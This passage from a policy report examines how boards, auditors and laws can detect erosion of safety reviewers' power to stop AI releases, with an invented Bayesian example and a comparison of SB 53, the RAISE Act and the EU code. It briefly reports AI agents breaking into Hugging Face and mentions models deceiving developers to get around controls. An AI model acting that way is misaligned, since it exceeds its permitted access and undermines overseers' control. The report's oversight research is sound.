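An AI developer might put a model in a lower risk class than its tests implied because the tests overstated the danger. For example, a model can answer written questions about a pathogen and still be little help in a laboratory. A company can also keep a gap from showing by using weaker tests that produce the classification it wants, or by not defining what a result implies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and gave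 each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Nobody can calculate the gap unless the company writes down, before testing, which results lead to which class.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hypothetical developer stopped (delayed or restricted) 4 of its first 20 releases and none of the next 12. If the true rate were still 20%, the chance of no stops in 12 releases would be about 7% (0.8^12). But the 20% is an estimate from only 20 releases. If the four stops were scattered at random over all 32 releases, they would all fall among the first 20 about 13% of the time.

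An auditor can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that reviewers' authority has eroded, which neither figure gives. The rule multiplies the odds of erosion before seeing the evidence by how much more likely that evidence is if authority has eroded than if it has not. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% probability of erosion, or odds of 1 to 4, and assumes that reviewers stop only 5% of releases if their authority has eroded. The chance of seeing no stops in 12 releases is then 54% if erosion has happened.

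If authority has not fallen, the auditor considers two possibilities equally likely. One is that nothing has changed, in which case the chance of no stops is 7%. The other is that product teams have learned to submit safer models, so the stop rate is 5% and the chance of no stops is 54%, the same as under erosion. The average of the two chances is about 30%. A lack of stops is therefore only 1.8 times as likely with erosion as without it (54% ÷ 30%), and the probability of erosion rises from 20% to 31%.

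The auditor then finds that the company sets more launch dates before reviews end, and that more reviewers report undue pressure. Suppose each sign has a 60% chance of appearing if stop authority has eroded and a 20% chance if it has not. If the signs are independent, each multiplies the odds of erosion by three, and the probability rises to 80%.

The two signs may not be independent. An ambitious sales target could lead managers both to fix release dates earlier and to press reviewers for quick answers, even if a reviewer who found a serious problem could still stop the release. Once the auditor knows about the early dates, the reports of pressure are less surprising. Suppose the reports then have a 90% chance of appearing if stop authority is eroding and a 60% chance if it isn't. They would multiply the odds of erosion by only 1.5. If the two signs always appear together, the second leaves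 the odds unchanged.

| Evidence | Probability of erosion |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 20% |
| No stops in 12 releases | 31% |
| Plus two independent signs | 80% |
| Plus two signs that partly share a cause | 67% |
| Plus two signs that always appear together | 57% |

The result also depends on the starting probability. An auditor who began at 5% would reach only 30% with the partly related signs. These probabilities are guesses, and the main benefit of writing them down is that a colleague can see which one they disagree with.

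Testing whether the product teams have improved may be more useful than looking for more signs of erosion. The auditor could give outside testers several of the latest 12 models as the product teams first submitted them. If the testers found as many serious problems as reviewers had found in the first 20, the teams had probably not improved. Ruling out improvement would raise the probability of erosion to about 66% based on the stop record alone, assuming improvement was equally likely with or without erosion. That is a larger increase than either of the other signs would give alone.

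### Setting a baseline

The baseline should come from before the pressure increased. Someone who began measuring at Moody's in 2005 would have treated an already overloaded group as normal, when the useful comparison was with 1999. The boom is well under way at AI developers, so a baseline taken today may already include some erosion. Companies can partly reconstruct earlier years from calendars, access logs and old drafts. OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would be one reference point, although GPT-4 was a very different product from an agent that can run commands.

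The baseline should then stay fixed. If review time falls by 10% a year and the board compares each year only with the last, no single report looks alarming, but after five years review time has fallen by 41%. NASA's "elastic waistband" stretched in the same way. When a company has a good reason to change a definition, it can calculate the indicator under both definitions for a year so that the change does not hide a trend.

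Trends within one company are usually more informative than comparisons between companies. OpenAI's instruction to avoid disruptive recommendations, for example, could make its stop rate lower than a rival's even if its reviewers had more influence. Companies also differ in how many minor updates they review. A ranking by stop rate would mostly reflect these choices and would tempt companies to stage a few harmless delays.

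An indicator can hold steady at a bad level. The FDA's drug safety office had so little authority before Vioxx that its indicators might have stayed flat for years. A board should ask whether the level is acceptable as well as whether it is changing, particularly where a reviewer's bonus depends on launches or the person responsible for the launch date sets the reviewer's pay.

Stops and overrides accumulate slowly at an AI developer. Review time and launch dates can be recorded for every release, including those that nobody tried to stop, so they may show a change sooner. Surveys also produce regular results, but in a team of 40, four people changing their answers moves the result by ten percentage points, so the board should see the raw numbers beside every percentage.

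### Telling revision from erosion

When a rule changes, the auditor can ask about the reason for the change, its timing, who approved it, and its direction.

| | More consistent with revision | More consistent with erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The company recorded new evidence about the danger or the rule before proposing the change | The company cites a rival, a missed deadline or convenience |
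| Timing | No product needed the change | A product could not have gone ahead without it |
| Approver | Reviewers supported it, and someone with no stake in the launch approved it | The person responsible for the launch approved it over reviewers' objections |
| Direction | Some rules become stricter, or another check does the old rule's job | Rules only become looser, and nothing replaces them |

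A company can invent a reason for a rule change afterwards more easily than it can fake the timing or approval, so dated drafts matter more than the published explanation. The direction of change is most useful over several revisions. A company that is learning should tighten some rules, but if it deliberately started with cautious guesses, it would have good reason to loosen more rules than it tightens.

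Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues propose a related test in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026). They apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies and argue that rule changes should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events if it is coming to accept lower standards. They suggest recording whether each revision tightens or loosens a company's published framework, then comparing the revision dates with those of incidents and rivals' moves. They have not yet done this and acknowledge that the existing revisions and the departures of safety researchers fit both explanations.

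The test would be worth running, but safety information and competitive events are hard to separate. A rival's release, for example, can reveal a new danger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some have made their promises depend on what competitors do. Under a simple coding scheme, these changes would count as accepting lower standards. The companies would reply that whether a pause makes anyone safer depends partly on what competitors do. The other questions help here, because a company can sincerely make that argument without changing its rule just before a release or ignoring its own reviewers.

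A change can pass all four questions and still leave reviewers weaker, so the auditor should also write down what a reviewer could demand the day before the change and the day after. If the reviewer has lost a power, the board can decide whether the reason for the change justifies the loss.

### How published proposals compare

Several organisations have proposed ways to measure governance or safety culture at AI developers. Most of these measures assess a company's written commitments or its staff's willingness to speak up. They are useful, but they do not show whether an objection changes what the company does.

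Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them scores between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. These scores provide a baseline for formal authority, since anyone can rescore a later version and see what changed. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and that it was often unclear who held a veto. They also warn that companies may not do what their documents describe. A developer could raise its score by writing a detailed veto into its policy, even if it ignored the person who holds it.

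In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, keeping 35 from the previous edition so that readers can follow changes. One indicator is whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, which the institute judges from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. In the accompanying survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said that their whistleblowing policies let employees report pressure to compromise safety standards. To track that pressure, a board would also need to know how many employees reported it and what happened next. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

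The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to the indicators above. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that staff use and managers act on, and no retaliation. It also requires companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and to include in the assessment any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. With expiry dates added, this would be close to a waiver register. But the code sets no formula for its culture indicators, which do not include overrides. A survey about comfort is also not enough, since most respondents to the FAA's staff survey were comfortable raising concerns, yet about half expected the agency not to address them.

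A survey of staff at six AI developers is also under way. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, developed it with Coventry University. Its questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. To protect respondents, every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI does not rank companies. These protections are sensible, but they may make it impossible to track undue pressure at any one company.

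Some researchers doubt that culture can be tracked with indicators at all. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as something a company can install, like an operating system. It argues that culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior operator overruling a senior one. If so, a culture score is a poor target for managers, who can raise it with training and posters. A better indicator is whether a junior reviewer has recently stopped something, and what happened to that reviewer afterwards.

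Tracking too many indicators can also be a problem. The FAA's expert panel found that employees at all levels of Boeing were unfamiliar with its safety metrics and struggled to tell them apart. A board might start with the override rate, early launch dates, the burden of proof and the undue-pressure question, and investigate the other indicators when one of these changes. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each has different weaknesses, but the invented example shows that combining them works best when they do not all respond to the same sales target.

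People whose bonuses depend on the indicators should not choose them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors set their own criteria, protect them against gaming, and use governance records and staff interviews as well as tests of models. They warn that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. They also expect less intensive audits, the only kind feasible today, to be better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate deception. The same is probably true of these indicators, which have a reasonable chance of revealing gradual erosion at a company that keeps honest records but much less chance at one that falsifies them.

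## What outsiders can see, and what boards and staff can do

Most of the thirteen indicators can't be measured without access to records that stay inside the company. Outsiders can count how often a developer loosened its published rules just before a release, and can use news reports and online profiles to roughly estimate staff departures.

| | Can usually obtain | Usually cannot obtain |
|---|---|---|
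| The public | Framework versions, model reports, release dates, announced departures | Whether any reviewer objected |
| Staff | What happened to their own objections, and often the launch plan | Colleagues' pay, what executives told the board |
| Auditors under contract | Whatever the contract allows, such as drafts and interviews | Records the company keeps back, and sometimes permission to publish |
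| The board | Any document it asks for | Concerns that nobody wrote down or passed on |
| Regulators | Incident reports, confidential risk summaries, documents under subpoena | Ordinary disagreements that led to no incident |

### The public record of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared about three weeks later. The public was already using the model by then, so calling the release experimental did little to reduce the risk. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that outside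 testers had examined the model.

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and planned to revise it within three months. TechCrunch reported that the company missed the deadline without acknowledging it. The finished version came out in August. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, one of its safety advisers, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until August.

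The model card Meta published with Llama 4 in April 2025 described tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave almost no figures. Meta has argued that releasing its models openly lets outsiders assess them, and the French developer Mistral makes a similar argument in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Outsiders can test what an open model does, but they can't learn from it whether the company's own reviewers wanted to hold it back.

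A late or thin report on a model is weak evidence that stop authority is eroding, because reviewers may have finished before the release while the company was slow to publish. A release that went ahead before they finished would be much more worrying. The public cannot tell which happened, but the developer could show this by publishing the date its reviewers approved the model.

By mid-2026 all three companies had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Its reviewers wrote that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions. At xAI they found no defined decision-maker and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. Outsiders therefore have little baseline for judging whether stop authority at these companies is weakening.

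### How far to trust the July 2026 index

These findings come from the institute's AI Safety Index, which covers six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then across the six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

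Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven experts had graded every area, a grade one full letter higher from one expert in one area would have added about 0.024 to OpenAI's overall score (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6), probably enough to turn its C into a C+.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, and that poor practices are hard to distinguish from limited disclosure. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The evidence predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the release that OpenAI cancelled in September.

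Anyone can check the finding that pause commitments had weakened by comparing the published frameworks, so it is more reliable than the grades. One expert judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, each made this support conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms, which a reviewer inside one company cannot bring about.

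### What the law adds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

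| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the European Commission gained power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026 |
| To the public | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
| To the regulator | Summaries of risk from internal use every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
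| Changes to a framework | Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change | The same | Record how and why it changed, and send it to the regulator |
| Staff | Protection for employees who handle the most serious risks | Nothing specific to AI | A commitment not to retaliate, alongside EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

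None of the three requires a company to publish how often it overruled its reviewers. Still, the duty to justify changes is useful, because few frameworks come with the log of changes and reasons that Stelling and colleagues wanted. But SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, and the justification need not say who approved the change or whether reviewers agreed. The 30-day deadline also lets a company loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model under it on 10 June, and explain the change on 1 July.

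SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. A reviewer whose company skips a promised review can therefore point to the law, which was impossible when frameworks were purely voluntary. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or more vaguely. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

The incident rules would miss a lot. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), all but one category of reportable incident involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably have been reportable only under this last category.

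### Who the law protects

SB 53 protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or a colleague with power to investigate. If such an employee sues over a dismissal, they must show that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts deciding whether to intervene early must consider the chilling effect on colleagues.

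This puts the heavier burden of proof on the employer, but few people benefit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticises the narrowed eligibility. Employees who are not eligible must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom an employee may report, so it would probably not have covered what OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had told METR.

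New York's law lost more before it took effect. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March 2026 amendments removed an annual independent audit requirement, protections for employees and contractors against retaliation, and a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The new oversight office can write further rules, so it could restore some of the reporting, such as a count of overrides.

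### Audits and enforcement

Illinois went further in July 2026 by passing a law that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. California followed in September with two laws on the auditors themselves (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). One sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The register is not required until 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association warned that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

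The most important enforcement action so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. It alleges that a culture of "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" led to the summer's break-ins, and that the company obstructed the investigation. The attorney general served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has yet tested these allegations. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) does not mention SB 53, so the case may reveal little about how that law works. If the complaint is accurate, even a state with subpoena power could not quickly obtain the internal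 record.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The White House has urged Congress to override them, and in late September executives from leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### A written answer to every objection

Boards can respond to a warning sign without waiting for a law. The mildest response is to require anyone who proceeds despite an objection to answer it in writing before the release. The answer should quote the reviewer's objection, name the person who decided to proceed, and give the reasons. The board or the chief executive can require this across the company, and a reviewer can ask for a written answer without anyone's permission.

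Putting objections in writing takes a few hours per dispute and makes it possible to count overrides. Lawyers may resist, because a written objection could be used in a lawsuit like California's, and Moody's reportedly kept controversial matters off paper. A board can reply that without a written objection, it also can't show that it took the risk seriously.

Staff can strengthen the record by filing objections in the company's review system and saying what evidence would change their minds. Taking copies home may break confidentiality rules and give the company a separate reason to fire them.

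### Direct access to independent directors

The board can also decide on its own to meet reviewers without executives present. These meetings should be regular, so that asking for one is not an accusation. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet separately with their internal auditors. SB 53 provides a weaker version, an anonymous channel whose reports must reach officers and directors at least once a quarter, which is too slow if a launch is a week away.

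Access helps only if the directors understand what they hear. A committee without technical knowledge should have its own adviser. Otherwise, it may ask the chief executive whether the reviewer is right.

### An outside audit of overrides

If the written answers seem to lack substance, or there are suspiciously few of them, the board can hire an outside auditor to compare draft reviews with final ones and interview the people involved. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, which is narrower than such an audit. A regulator can investigate, and a law like Illinois's can require audits, though a compliance audit doesn't have to examine overrides.

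The auditor, rather than the company's managers, has to choose which decisions to examine. Suppose a company made 60 review decisions in a year, and in six of them an objection vanished without new evidence. An auditor who examines 20 at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the six. If managers pick the 20, they could leave out all six.

An auditor whom the developer pays faces much the same pressure as Moody's did from the banks, since a harsh report may lose it next year's contract. The Future of Life Institute lists payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to outside testers as a limit on their independence. The best evidence on how to reduce this pressure comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and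 paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Its results also may not carry over to AI audits, because measuring pollution is easier than judging a safety dispute.

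A board can copy part of this by having independent directors choose the auditor, fixing the fee and term in advance, and giving up any veto over publication. Only a regulator or an industry-wide fund can assign auditors at random. Independent experts may also be scarce. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the state office that receives incident reports. AI auditors could copy the Dodd-Frank rule that requires rating agencies to recheck the work of analysts who leave to join a client.

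### Board approval for dismissing a senior reviewer

European banking law forbids a bank from removing its head of risk management without the board's prior approval. An AI developer's board could adopt the same rule now for roles such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The rule should also cover reassignment and the end of a fixed term, since OpenAI's leadership could decline to renew a group member's one-year term.

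If a dismissal is urgent, for example because a reviewer is leaking dangerous information, the company can suspend the reviewer's access immediately and keep them on full pay while the board decides. The rule would not cover junior researchers, but a board could ask to see the file whenever the company dismisses one who objected in the past year. Neither measure would add much protection if the board always agrees with the chief executive.

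### A hold on release

The strongest response is to stop the release or internal use until someone resolves the objection. At OpenAI, the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee can order this, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can. Directors elsewhere can generally instruct the chief executive, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so directors who overruled him could lose their seats.

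SB 53 gives no regulator the power to block a release, and New York dropped its ban. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive, a power designed for other purposes, to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

A board could let a single senior reviewer put a release on hold for, say, 14 days, after which the hold would expire unless the board renewed it. If reviewers did this for one release in six, a company with six releases a year would delay one release a year by two weeks. During the hold, the people who want to release the model should have to answer the reviewer's objection, as the managers of the shuttle Discovery did in 2009.

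Boards would normally begin with milder responses, such as an audit, since most warning signs turn out to have an innocent explanation. But an audit takes months. If a launch is a week away and a serious objection has no written answer, directors should put the launch on hold first and use the time to get that answer.
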